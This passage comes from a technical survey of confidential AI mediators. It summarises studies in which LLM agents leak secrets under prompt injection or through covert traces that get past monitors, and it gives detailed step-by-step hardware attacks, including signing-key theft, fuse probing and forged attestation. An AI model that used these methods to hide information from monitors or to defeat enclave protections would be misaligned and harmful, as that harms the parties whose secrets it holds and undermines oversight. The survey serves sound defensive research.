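*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included stronger models. A second model that had not seen the agent's private record read its reply and tried to reconstruct the private facts. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11.3% and GPT-5.5 leaked 19.3%, with the facts weighted by how much harm their disclosure could do. Training against an opponent of this kind reduced Llama-3.1-8B's leakage from 37.0% to 5.6%, while its usefulness rose slightly. Its remaining leaks often came from adding a supporting fact that nobody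 had asked for.

Agents also leak when nobody attacks them. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) ran 200 negotiations in which three to seven agents had a common task and private interests. Even with a list of what to keep private, GPT-5 agents leaked 25.0% of it and Gemini 2.5 Pro agents 50.7%. Most of the leaks were hints, and GPT-5 agents fully disclosed only 5.0% of the private information. Agents that met more of the task's requirements also tended to leak more. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain et al., 2026) found the same pattern in conversations between pairs of small open models, where leakage rose by up to three times when a conversation lasted six turns instead of one.

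These experiments all tested delegates, which hold one side's secrets and talk to the other side, rather than a neutral mediator that holds both sides' secrets. The results apply most directly to NDAI, where the manufacturer's agent can try injections and pretexts on the seller's agent. The injection findings are also relevant to a neutral mediator, because it has to read documents written by parties with an interest in the result. An injection could do more harm in a mediator, since the other side's secrets are in the same context. But the leakage rates don't apply to a mediator, because it doesn't need to hold a free-form conversation and its program can restrict what it sends out.

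An open model also makes it easier for an attacker to prepare hostile inputs offline, as Shumailov and colleagues point out. The seller could rehearse injections on its own copy of the model, just as it could rehearse forgeries.

### Leaks that a reader would miss

A secret can affect a model's writing even when the model has been told to keep it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then read two stories and guessed which one had been written by a model given a particular word. The secret word never appeared in any story, but for some models the guesses were right almost 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

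When the researchers told the models to avoid all associations with the word, most wrote about something so different that the guesser usually picked the wrong story. An observer who knew this could reverse the guess. Short jokes revealed nothing, and five-paragraph essays revealed little for most models, apparently because the form left less room for choice. A mediator's explanation of a price would probably leave less choice than a story but more than a one-word answer.

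Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that such traces can reveal exact numbers. They gave eight commercial models a secret number to protect, then made ordinary, unrelated requests. All eight models refused every direct request for the number, but a small model trained to interpret answers to the unrelated requests recovered 82% of the four-digit numbers held by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers found that models tend to avoid the digits they are protecting, which leaves a pattern.

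The attack requires several answers from a model holding the same secret, so an attacker can learn little from a single short session. It also requires an instruction that identifies the protected value. When that instruction was one line long, attackers guessed the secret digits held by Claude Opus 4.6 no better than chance, but with a detailed confidentiality policy they got 64% of them right. Telling a mediator at length to protect the manufacturer's price limit could therefore make the limit easier to infer. It would be safer to keep the limit out of the model's context and let ordinary code compare it with the price.

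### Training and filtering a mediator

Duddu and He designed their Trusted Model Environment to let a mediator answer in free text. They assume that the enclave is sound and don't consider hardware leaks. They don't trust the host, and they assume that any party may know how the defences work and send hostile questions. A document's owner lists the details that no answer may reveal.

The first defence is a form of training. Developers can train a model to refuse a collection of hostile prompts, but an attacker may then find a new one. Latent adversarial training instead works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and answering. It alternates between two steps:

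1. Find the small change to the activations that makes the model most likely to reveal a protected detail.
2. Adjust the model so that it withholds the detail despite that change.

In symbols, the training adjusts the model to minimise the average of:

[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log(1 − P(leak | h + δ))] + β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

Here h stands for the activations, δ for the change, and ε for the largest change allowed (unrelated to the ε of differential privacy). The first term grows as a leak becomes more likely. The second term, weighted by β, measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model, and keeps training from making the model useless.

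The second defence is the monitor and rewriting model described earlier. The monitor checks for indirect descriptions of a secret as well as its exact words, and the program treats an answer as a leak if it can't interpret the monitor's verdict. The enclave signs the verdict and any rewritten answer, so the host can't skip the check unnoticed.

The table shows the results for questions about a private document. "Any leakage" includes paraphrases. Indirect questions ask the model to describe or spell out a secret. Answer quality is the overlap with a correct answer, from 0 to 1.

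| Model and protection | Literal leakage, hostile questions | Any leakage, hostile questions | Any leakage, indirect questions | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, enclave only | 100% | 100% | 64% | 0.64 |
| With training | 18% | 20% | 21% | 0.56 |
| With training and filter | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0.62 |
| gemma-2-9b, enclave only | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0.81 |
| With training | 11% | 12% | 34% | 0.79 |
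| With training and filter | 1% | 1% | 5% | 0.80 |
| OLMo-2-7B, enclave only | 57% | 59% | 66% | 0.73 |
| With training | 16% | 21% | 19% | 0.68 |
| With training and filter | 1% | 2% | 3% | 0.71 |

Accuracy on general knowledge and common-sense questions fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. In the test most like mediation, the models had to identify which categories several private collections had in common. The two defences reduced leakage to 2–4% there too, but gemma-2-9b's score on the task fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

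This is a large improvement over an enclave alone, but a party could try more than once. If each hostile question had an independent 2% chance of success, a party that asked fifty would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A mediator with these defences would still need to limit the number of questions.

The true leakage could also be higher than the table shows. Duddu and He used software to mark names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers as secrets, and they acknowledge that they didn't count leaks of anything the software missed. A battery recipe's secrets are more likely to be temperatures and proportions, which the seller would have to list itself. The same model, Qwen3-8B, was also both the monitor and the judge that measured paraphrased leakage, so a hint it failed to recognise would pass the filter and count as safe. In a separate check, the monitor caught between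 75 and 98% of leaks, depending on the task and the model.

Duddu and He also tested an attacker who optimises questions against both the model and the monitor, and report that the trained models resisted. But the test counted only literal leakage, and an attacker trying to get past a monitor has good reason to use paraphrase or a code. The models were also small. Holtzman and West found no hidden traces of the secret word in Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, but with 70 billion the guesser was right 84% of the time. A larger mediator might judge recipes better but conceal secrets less well.

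### Stricter designs and what they cost

A program can avoid relying on a monitor's judgement by allowing only a few possible outputs. With N permitted outputs, a session can reveal at most log₂ N bits, however much someone has manipulated the model. A choice between "suitable" and "unsuitable" can reveal at most one bit, and the scale from 1 to 10 that Shumailov and colleagues suggest can reveal about 3.3. The designer has to count error messages and time-outs as outputs too, since an attacker could use an injected instruction to trigger them.

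Even a fixed format can carry enough information to reveal a secret. A price in steps of €10,000 up to €10.24 million has 1,024 possible values, so a manipulated model could use it to pass on the manufacturer's exact limit. This is another reason to let the model judge only suitability. The main drawback of a fixed format is that nobody gets an explanation. A seller whose recipe fails because of a single solvent would not find out that another might have worked.

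Another design uses a separate model for each party's text. One model reads the recipe and fills in a form with the coating temperature, solvent and moisture limit. A second does the same for the factory, and ordinary code compares the forms. An injected line in the seller's notes reaches only a model that has never seen the manufacturer's data. It can make that model fill in the form falsely, but the seller could have lied anyway. AirGapAgent, a system that Sharma and colleagues describe, similarly protects a user's data by restricting what the model receives. However, someone has to design the form in advance and, as with a fixed list of proofs, may not think to include corrosion.

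Bargaining agents can communicate through a message firewall, a program that checks or rewrites every message between them. A strict firewall passes only structured messages, such as an offer or a question from an agreed list, so free-text instructions never reach the other agent. A looser one lets a language model rewrite the text, but an agent may be able to manipulate that model. Even structured offers can reveal private information. Liu cites work by Rani on inferring an agent's price limit from its offers and on randomising the offers to prevent this.

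Caution can also prevent deals. One model committed fewer breaches when Liu gave it instructions designed to protect its principal, but the share of its negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 59% to 26%. In *SNEAK* (2026), which tests the ability to write useful messages without giving away a secret, people's messages were highly useful and leaked much less than those of language models. Better models may therefore be able to protect secrets while losing fewer deals.

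| Design | What a manipulated model could still reveal | What the parties give up |
|---|---|---|
| Free text with training and a filter | Anything the monitor doesn't recognise | Speed and some accuracy |
| A price chosen by the model | Up to 10 bits with 1,024 possible prices | An explanation |
| "Suitable" or "unsuitable" | 1 bit per session | An explanation and a price from the model |
| Separate models and forms | Nothing about the other party beyond the result of the comparison | Facts that the form doesn't ask for |
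| Firewall with structured messages | Whatever the choice and order of messages can carry | Flexible bargaining |

For the battery sale, the companies could combine these designs. Separate models would fill in the forms, and code would compare the forms and handle the price limits. Another model could read both the recipe and the production data to look for unexpected problems, but it could return only one of eight standard results, such as "no problem found" or "possible damage to equipment". This result would reveal at most three bits per session, and the check might still catch the corrosive additive. If the companies reached a deal, a model that had read only the recipe could explain the recipe to the manufacturer at length.

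## How have secrets leaked out of enclaves?

The safeguards described so far work only if the enclave hides its contents from the host, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around this since 2015. Most of their attacks use side channels, which are unintended signals, such as timing or memory accesses, that reveal something about a secret. An enclave produces many such signals because it shares a processor with the host's software. The host also decides when the enclave runs, which memory it gets and what it can read from disk.

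Chip makers don't promise to prevent side-channel attacks. Asad and colleagues list them among the attacks that SEV-SNP leaves out of scope, and Intel excludes them for TDX. Designers of AI services often exclude them too. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), a design for running language models confidentially in the cloud, does so as "standard CVM [confidential virtual machine] practice". A service can therefore meet all its stated security goals and still leak the battery recipe.

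### What a host can observe

Computers divide memory into pages, usually of 4 kilobytes. The host can make a page unavailable. When the enclave next needs that page, the processor pauses the enclave and notifies the host, which restores the page and lets the enclave continue. The host never sees the contents of the pages, but it can sometimes infer them from the order in which the enclave uses the pages. A spell checker, for example, looks up each word at a fixed place in its dictionary, so the sequence of pages can reveal the text.

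A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data in 64-byte lines. The host and the enclave often share one, so the host can time its own memory accesses to work out which lines the enclave has just used. This reveals the enclave's memory use in finer detail than tracking pages does, because each page contains 64 lines.

Transient execution can reveal the data itself. To save time, a processor runs some instructions before checking whether the program is allowed to run them. If the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the instructions may already have changed the cache. An attacker can then use cache timing to recover the discarded value.

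A host can also make the processor miscalculate by lowering its voltage, which can expose cryptographic keys. An RSA signing key depends on two secret primes, p and q, whose product N is public. Programs often compute a signature in two halves, one for each prime. If a fault corrupts only the half for p, the correct signature s and the faulty signature s′ differ by a multiple of q but not of p. Anyone with both signatures can then find q by computing the greatest common divisor of s − s′ and N.

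Processors also contain small buffers for data in transit. If the processor doesn't clear a buffer, a later operation may return stale data that an enclave left there.

Encrypted memory can leak through repetition. AMD's scheme encrypts a block P at address a as:

C = E(P ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

Here E is encryption under the virtual machine's key, T(a) is a value that depends on the address, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. The formula doesn't depend on time, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a mediator stores "accept" or "reject" at one address after each offer. The ciphertext there takes only two values, so a host that can read it can tell which offers got the same answer, and learning one answer reveals the rest.

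### The SGX record

Researchers used most of these methods against SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting a single program.

| Attack | What it exploited | What it recovered | Intel's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled-channel attacks (2015) | Page faults | Whole text documents | Left protection to software developers |
| Foreshadow (2018) | Transient execution | Enclave memory, including Intel's attestation keys | Microcode that clears the cache, and new attestation keys |
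| Plundervolt (2019) | Low voltage | RSA and AES encryption keys | Updates that disable the software voltage control |
| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Stale data in a buffer | Encryption and attestation keys, within seconds | Microcode and software updates |
| Downfall (2023) | Stale data in vector registers, through transient execution | Encryption keys from other programs, with enclaves also exposed | Microcode that slowed some programs considerably |

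Microcode is low-level processor software that the chip maker can update after sale. Foreshadow's theft of attestation keys was especially serious because someone with such a key can sign reports for an enclave that doesn't exist.

The flaws were present long before anyone published them. Foreshadow and Downfall both affected chips that Intel had sold since 2015. Daniel Moghimi, who discovered Downfall, reported it to Intel almost a year before the company released a fix and the public learned of the flaw.

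Installing a fix takes longer still, because Intel writes the microcode, the server maker usually packages it in a firmware update, and the operator has to install it and restart the machine. Intel gives operators time to do this before its attestation service starts marking unpatched machines as out of date. *SGX.Fail* (van Schaik et al.) examined the consequences for a privacy-focused blockchain and a program that plays Blu-ray discs. Deployed machines could stay exposed for months after a public disclosure. The providers also had a commercial reason to keep accepting outdated machines, since rejecting them would have shut out customers.

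Two companies arranging a single battery sale can be stricter. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that an attestation report certifies the processor's model and microcode, so the seller's agent can refuse a machine without the latest fixes. But this check protects only against flaws the chip maker knows about, and a patch can't recover a recipe the host has already copied.

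### Confidential virtual machines continued the series

AMD's repeating ciphertexts led to practical attacks on confidential virtual machines. According to Asad and colleagues, current AMD processors offer ciphertext hiding, which stops the host from reading even the encrypted memory. The leak remains on older processors and wherever the feature is off, so the mediator's program should require ciphertext hiding. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) uses the host's ability to move encrypted pages around in memory to mount a chosen-plaintext attack, in which an attacker gets known values encrypted and compares the results with the ciphertext of a secret. TDX already prevented this kind of comparison by returning a fixed pattern to any outsider who tried to read its private memory.

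TDX was vulnerable to single-stepping, in which the host interrupts a virtual machine after every instruction. This makes other side channels much more precise. Intel added a defence in version 1.5.06 of its TDX module that stopped all the methods then known. *TDXploit*, published in 2025, describes a way around the defence that single-steps with more than 99.99% accuracy. This is more accurate than single-stepping was without the defence, because the attacker can work out the defence's internal state and predict what it will do.

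Skyfall, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published in November 2026, affects AMD processors. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attack begins when the host makes a virtual machine fail to start. By then, the processor has already copied part of the machine's saved state into its cache, and it doesn't clean up as it normally would. The host can then read what is left using an earlier group of flaws that AMD disclosed in July 2025. The researchers' page, *SKYFALL*, attributes this partly to gaps in the fixes for those flaws.

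The researchers recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key from a test machine. To get the key, they changed the machine's operating system so that it paused while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could use single-stepping instead.

Skyfall requires control of the hypervisor but no physical access, so a cloud company could carry it out on its own servers, as could someone who had broken into them. AMD's microcode fix is dated August 12, 2026, and The Hacker News reported that AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying firmware in November. Customers must then get an update from their server's maker.

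A key can be more useful to the host than a fragment of the recipe. If the host had the key for the encrypted channel, it could decrypt its stored copies of the seller's messages and read the whole recipe.

Skyfall is one of several recent attacks on AMD's design. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) lets an attacker read and write the memory of a fully attested machine. Mior, published in the same week as Skyfall, also forges attestation reports. Attackers can also use interposers, which physically intercept memory traffic, but both chip makers exclude such attacks from their guarantees.

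### How a mediator's tokenizer can reveal the recipe

Before a language model can process text, a program called a tokenizer turns it into numbers, usually on the CPU rather than the GPU. A common type splits each word into characters, then repeatedly checks a table to see which neighbouring pieces to join. A given word, such as "manganese", always causes the same series of lookups. Each table entry stays at the same address until the tokenizer restarts, so a host that knows where the entries are can reconstruct the text from the sequence of addresses the tokenizer reads.

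*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tracked memory accesses inside TDX-protected virtual machines on three generations of Intel server processors. TDX prevents the host from editing a virtual machine's page tables, but it gives the host commands to temporarily block ranges of memory, which are needed for tasks such as moving machines between servers. The attack combined these commands with cache observations to record which cache lines the tokenizer used. From a single recording, it reconstructed users' prompts with an average similarity to the original of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3.

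This is the most direct threat to a mediator because an attested GPU doesn't prevent it and it needs only one session. Deleting the recipe after failed talks doesn't help, since the host already has its recording. But a reconstruction that is 91.5% similar might still contain a wrong temperature or proportion, and a battery recipe is much longer than a typical prompt. A competent chemist could probably correct some of the errors, though.

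The host must first find the table entries by having the tokenizer process known text. The host normally can't send text to the mediator, but the manufacturer can, so the two could work together. Restarting the tokenizer before it reads the seller's documents would make the entries harder to find, because they would move.

Intel and AMD have not treated this as a hardware defect. Intel pointed out in its reply, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), that software inside the enclave can prevent the leak by following its side-channel guidance. AMD classes the techniques as known and "out-of-scope" in its own *TDXRay* notice. Hornetz and colleagues warned Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2025. The two companies in the battery sale would need to check that their mediator's tokenizer follows Intel's guidance, because the hardware doesn't enforce it.

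### When shortcuts in the model reveal the text

The main calculations in a language model are safer than the tokenizer. A standard model multiplies the same large tables of numbers for every text, so its memory accesses follow nearly the same pattern for a battery recipe as for a poem. Many methods of making models faster skip work that a particular text doesn't need, which makes the pattern depend more on the text.

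*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) attacked one of these shortcuts. In some models, many neurons output zero for any given token, so the serving software doesn't load their weights. Which neurons are active depends on the token. In the models tested, each neuron's weights filled at least a page of memory, so the host could tell from page faults which neurons the software had used.

In principle, 15 on-or-off neurons can distinguish 2¹⁵, or 32,768, tokens, enough to cover the smallest vocabulary in the study, which had 32,000. In practice, the patterns overlap, so the researchers watched up to 100 neurons and used the model's own predictions to choose between matching tokens. They recovered both prompts and responses from a TDX machine, with scores above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap where 1 is a perfect match. With fewer neurons, the recovered text could look right but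 contain errors, such as the year 2001 in place of 1984 in one test with 40 neurons.

Watching 100 neurons slowed the model by only 3.7 to 7.2%, which makes the attack hard to notice. Watching every neuron in the first layer slowed it by 33 to 114%. Hornetz and colleagues suggest that a program inside the enclave could check for unusual numbers of page faults, but an attacker who watches only a few neurons causes far fewer of them.

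The attack needs a copy of the model's weights. Using an open model lets the two companies inspect their mediator, but it also gives the host that copy, which makes spying easier. Keeping a small set of adjustments to the model secret provided little protection. With up to 400 neurons, the attack still scored above 0.9 for all five models.

Jo and colleagues attacked models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters running on a CPU. A large mediator would normally run on GPUs, where the host can't observe memory accesses in the same way. But some systems move the less active neurons to the CPU to save GPU memory. When the researchers assumed that half the neurons ran there, they could still recover the text perfectly for three of the five models. The companies should therefore avoid this technique, even though similar ones can double a model's speed.

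### Other signals that depend on the text

There is less evidence on other signals, particularly for enclaves. Forough and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that nobody had systematically studied leaks from attention patterns, key-value caches or speculative decoding inside enclaves. The risk depends largely on how the companies set up the mediator.

- **Embedding lookups.** A model begins by fetching a row of numbers for each token. *I Know What You Said* (2025) reports that another program on the same computer can use the cache to follow these lookups and recover text. That research concerned local models without an enclave, but a mediator that did the lookups on its main processor would have a similar weakness.
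- **Expert routing.** Many large models contain separate groups of weights, called experts, and use only a few for each token. If the experts are in ordinary memory, page faults could show which ones the model chose. Jo and colleagues also cite attacks that stole text from other users whose requests were in the same batch. A mediator that handles one session at a time avoids those.
- **Shared caches.** A service may save its work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) describes how an attacker can detect this from faster responses and guess a prompt piece by piece. If a secret consists of four tokens with 100 plausible values each, guessing them in order takes at most 400 tests instead of 100 million. A stateless mediator avoids this.
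- **Speculative decoding.** To save time, a small model can guess the next few tokens and let the large model check them. Correct guesses produce faster output, so the pace depends on the text. Jo and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues showing that this can reveal information about prompts.
- **Output length.** Encryption hides the letters in a message but not how many there are. "Suitable" has eight letters and "unsuitable" has ten, so the host could learn the verdict from the size of the encrypted reply. If the mediator sends its answer token by token, each message also reveals the length of one token. It should send the whole answer at once, padded to a fixed size and at a fixed time.
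- **Retrieval.** The host runs the virtual disk and can see which sectors the enclave requests, even when their contents are encrypted. If the mediator looked up manganese in a chemistry library on that disk, the host might be able to tell which entry it read. Loading the whole library into memory at the start would remove this signal, though page faults could still show which parts the mediator used.

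### Hiding the pattern of memory accesses

The general defence is constant-time code, which carries out the same instructions and uses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. Suppose a program compares a bid with the seller's reserve price digit by digit and stops at the first difference. The time it takes then reveals how many digits match. A constant-time version compares every digit. When it has to choose between two results, x and y, it computes both and combines them:

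result = c × x + (1 − c) × y

The result is x if c is 1 and y if c is 0. The host sees the same work in both cases. A price comparison is easy to write this way, which is another reason to let ordinary code handle the price limits.

Table lookups are harder to protect. The simplest way to protect them is to read the whole table for every lookup. Llama 3.1's tokenizer has 128,000 vocabulary entries and 280,147 rules for joining pieces, so a document that needed 50,000 lookups would require about 20 billion reads.

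Oblivious RAM achieves the same goal with fewer reads by constantly changing where data are stored. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OTRO*, build on a version called square-root oblivious RAM. For a table of 10,000 entries, it works like this:

1. The program shuffles the entries together with 100 dummy entries, in a secret order.
2. For each lookup, it first reads through a short list of the entries it has used recently.
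3. If the entry it needs isn't on the list, the program fetches it from the shuffled table and adds it to the list. If the entry is on the list, the program fetches an unused dummy.
4. After 100 lookups, the list is full and the program shuffles everything again.

The host sees one fetch per lookup, always from a position that the program hasn't used since the last shuffle. The host therefore can't tell which entry the program looked up, or whether it looked up the same one twice.

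Reshuffling made the tokenizer 114 times slower in Lee and colleagues' tests. Without it, the tokenizer was 3.6 times slower. A different design, which arranges the table as a tree, made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower and the wait for the model's first token 3.1 times as long on average. Lee and colleagues reduced the delay from reshuffling by keeping several shuffled copies of the table. While one copy is being reshuffled, the others handle lookups, and the GPU processes the text that is already tokenized. On a TDX machine with an H100 GPU, three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters then responded to long prompts as quickly as they did without protection.

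Researchers disagree about how much delay is acceptable. Hornetz and colleagues consider their oblivious tokenizer practical because running the model takes much longer than tokenizing the text. Lee and colleagues call it impractical, citing a slowdown of 53 to 369 times. Their objection is strong for a chat service, where people expect an immediate reply, but two companies negotiating a €6 million sale could wait.

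Lee and colleagues' solution works because a tokenizer's tables are small and never change. A large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, and reshuffling them during a session would be far slower. The alternative is to do the work that the model would normally skip. If a model uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token, hiding which ones it uses means running all 128, or 16 times as much work in that part of the model. Tokenizers also run poorly on GPUs, so moving everything to the GPU isn't a complete answer. In Lee and colleagues' test, tokenizing was about 632 times slower there.

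Even an oblivious tokenizer reveals a document's approximate length. A three-page recipe might suggest a different kind of battery than a 300-page one, so the seller should pad its files to a standard length before sending them.

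## How has attestation been forged or misdirected?

A host that can fake attestation gets an exact copy of the recipe, while one that spies through a side channel has to extract it piece by piece and may get some of it wrong. The seller's agent checks the report, finds the agreed measurement and a valid signature, and sends the recipe over an encrypted channel. But the host holds the key to that channel, and the machine at the other end may be an ordinary computer with no enclave.

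The other protections fail too, because the agreed program was supposed to provide them. Nothing limits what leaves the machine, nothing deletes the recipe if talks fail, and the manufacturer's price limit is as exposed as the recipe. The host can also run the agreed model and return a plausible, signed "no deal", so neither company would have a reason to suspect anything.

Attestation protects the seller only if genuine hardware signed the report, the measurement belongs to the program that is running, and the agent's connection ends inside that program. Researchers have broken each condition, sometimes with cheap equipment and sometimes with software alone.

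### Stolen signing keys

An attacker can steal a signing key by using an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, to record or alter the server's memory traffic. The processor encrypts this traffic, but Intel's server chips, like AMD's, always produce the same ciphertext for the same value at the same address. Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers did not have this weakness. As Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail*, Intel gave up the stronger method to increase the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

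In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, an attack that exploits repeated ciphertexts on servers with DDR4 memory. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, the attacker has known values encrypted, records the resulting ciphertexts, and uses them as a codebook to decrypt the key that signs SGX's reports.

TEE.fail extended this to the newer DDR5 memory later the same year. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

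They needed to watch only one signing operation. Intel's keys use a signature scheme called ECDSA. To sign a hash h with the private key d, the enclave picks a fresh secret number k, derives a second number r from it, and computes the following, where all arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime:

s = (h + r × d) / k

The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns k can therefore calculate d as (s × k − h) / r. The attack finds k like this:

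1. The attacker, who controls the operating system, moves the enclave's data to the one memory channel that the interposer can observe, out of at least 16. The attacker also pauses the enclave at chosen moments.
2. To derive r, the enclave fills a table with precomputed values. The attacker records the ciphertext of each one.
3. The enclave works through k a few bits at a time and uses each group of bits to select a table entry. The attacker matches the ciphertext of the selected value to the record, which reveals those bits.

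If each group has four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries, and 64 matches reveal a 256-bit k.

Both SGX and TDX attestation depend on the stolen key, a provisioning key that Intel certifies for each machine. Chuang and colleagues could use it to sign a valid report for any program on any computer. The machine had all of Intel's fixes, so an agent that rejects outdated machines would have accepted these reports. Intel could revoke the key if it knew about the theft, but someone who buys a server and attacks it in private has no reason to tell Intel.

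A forged TDX report also undermines NVIDIA's attestation, even though the researchers didn't break an NVIDIA chip. A GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but the seller relies on the program in the virtual machine to make sure the mediator uses it. If the virtual machine's report is false, the seller has no evidence that the mediator uses that GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from a GPU in another computer as their own and passed NVIDIA's check while running an unprotected language-model service.

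An interposer also gets around two defences against software attacks, ciphertext hiding and constant-time code. On an AMD Zen 5 server, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine protected by both. The interposer reads the encrypted memory from the wires, where ciphertext hiding has no effect, and constant-time code doesn't hide whether the value at an address repeats. They also took a private key directly from another application's SGX enclave, so protecting Intel's own keys better would not be enough.

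Issuing new keys, as Intel did after Foreshadow, would not solve the problem, because an attacker could steal them the same way. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change how current processors encrypt memory.

### A root secret extracted with software alone

An attacker can sometimes steal a signing key without physical access to the machine. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software to extract the secret from which AMD's Milan processors, the first to support SEV-SNP, derive their signing keys.

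AMD had designed these keys so that a flaw in old firmware wouldn't endanger newer versions. Each chip contains a root seed, S. In simplified form, firmware version v receives a seed made by hashing S repeatedly:

seed(v) = H applied to S, 255 − v times

Someone who breaks into version 3 can hash its seed again to get the seed for version 2. Getting the seed for version 4 would mean reversing the hash, which is infeasible. But someone who has S can compute the key for every version.

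Shen and Qin first had to run their own code on the chip's security processor. Milan's startup code verifies AMD's signature on encrypted firmware but doesn't check the decrypted result. They tried about 2³² decryption keys, which took a few minutes on average, to find one that turned the first instruction into a jump to their code.

They then attacked the fuses that store S. The chip blocks software from reading these fuses after startup, but not from writing to them. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 and never back, which allows the following procedure:

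1. Set one bit of S to 1 and restart the machine.
2. Compare the chip's new signing key with the previous one. If the key has changed, the bit was 0. If it hasn't, the bit was already 1.
3. Repeat for all 256 bits.

Researchers had previously needed physical equipment to get this seed. Shen and Qin's attack requires control of the host and its firmware, and a cloud company has that control over its own servers.

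The researchers reported the fuse attack to AMD in April 2026. AMD replied that an internal expert did not believe "any action is necessary", because the attack starts from a flaw that the company had already disclosed in 2021. This answer is weak because AMD had contained the earlier flaw by relying on the chain of hashes to keep newer keys out of reach, and stealing S defeats that protection. AMD also can't repair the startup code in chips it has already sold.

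Checking the firmware version doesn't help the seller, because an attacker with S can sign a report for any version, including one that AMD hasn't released. The seller's agent should refuse Milan processors altogether. AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips also check the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first step of this attack.

### Genuine signatures on false measurements

Other attacks get genuine hardware to sign a false measurement without compromising the keys. Two of them work because server processors don't check whether encrypted memory is up to date.

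Battering RAM, published in 2025, used an interposer that KU Leuven priced at under 50 euros. The interposer makes two memory addresses point to the same location, so the host can reach an enclave's encrypted data through an address the processor doesn't protect, save the old ciphertext, and put it back later. An earlier attack, BadRAM, created such duplicate addresses by making a memory module report twice its real size, and the chip makers responded with software fixes that check for duplicates at startup. Battering RAM avoids this check by creating the duplicates afterwards. Keysight reports that the attack let the researchers read and write SGX memory in clear text and falsify attestation on AMD machines.

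DDR5 memory made duplicate addresses impractical, so *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) blocks writes to memory instead. Its interposer introduces an error into a write command and suppresses the resulting alert. The memory module discards the command and keeps the old data. The processor can't detect the missing write because the memory encryption doesn't show whether data are current. The parts cost $159 per set in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development, and the researchers have published the designs.

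On an Intel TDX server, a dishonest host could use DDRop to impersonate the mediator:

1. The host starts its own confidential virtual machine, containing a program with a back door.
2. It gives the machine a new page table, which determines the physical memory that the machine can reach. Intel's TDX module tries to clear the table, but the interposer drops those writes and leaves entries that the host prepared earlier.
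3. Through these entries, the virtual machine can reach the record in which TDX stores its measurement. It replaces the measurement with that of the program the two companies agreed to use.
4. The machine requests an attestation report, and the TDX module signs one containing the false measurement.

TDX's stronger memory-protection mode doesn't prevent this attack, because the record and the virtual machine share an encryption key. In the default mode, the host can also use DDRop against a genuine mediator by corrupting its settings. Each attempt has a 50% chance of switching on a debugging mode that lets the host read the mediator's memory. The host can then restore the original settings, and the mediator's attestation status doesn't change.

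The Mior attack achieves similar results on AMD machines without an interposer. As a server starts, AMD's security processor fills in SEV-SNP's table of page ownership. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the page of a research team at ETH Zurich, describes how attackers change the routing inside the chip so that these entries go to a device they control. The Hacker News reports that the team used a graphics card because it could return the entries if the security processor read them back. Startup then finishes normally, but part of the real table remains empty, including the entry that protects the table itself.

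The researchers used this gap to switch on debugging for a protected virtual machine and to read and write its memory. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. In another test, they copied a harmless program's measurement into a malicious virtual machine, which then produced valid reports describing the harmless program. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. A mediator's server would normally contain graphics cards, so the extra device is no obstacle.

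Mior follows two earlier attacks, RMPocalypse and Fabricked, that corrupted the same table during startup. The fix for Fabricked doesn't stop Mior. XCA also describes BreakFAST, which forged attestation by misdirecting the security processor's memory accesses. AMD has fixed individual flaws, but researchers have repeatedly found new attacks that a host can mount if it controls the machine before the enclave exists.

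| Attack | Access needed | Hardware | State of the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Interposer and control of the operating system | SGX on third-generation Intel Xeon (DDR4) | Intel considers it out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Interposer and control of the operating system | SGX and TDX on fifth-generation Xeon, SEV-SNP on AMD Zen 5 (DDR5) | Microcode can't change the encryption |
| Milan seed extraction | Control of the host and its firmware | AMD EPYC 7413 | AMD sees no need for action |
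| Battering RAM | Interposer and control of the host | SGX and SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 | The fixes for BadRAM don't stop it |
| DDRop | Interposer, hypervisor and BIOS | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP servers with DDR5, with forged reports shown on TDX | The encryption still has no check for stale data |
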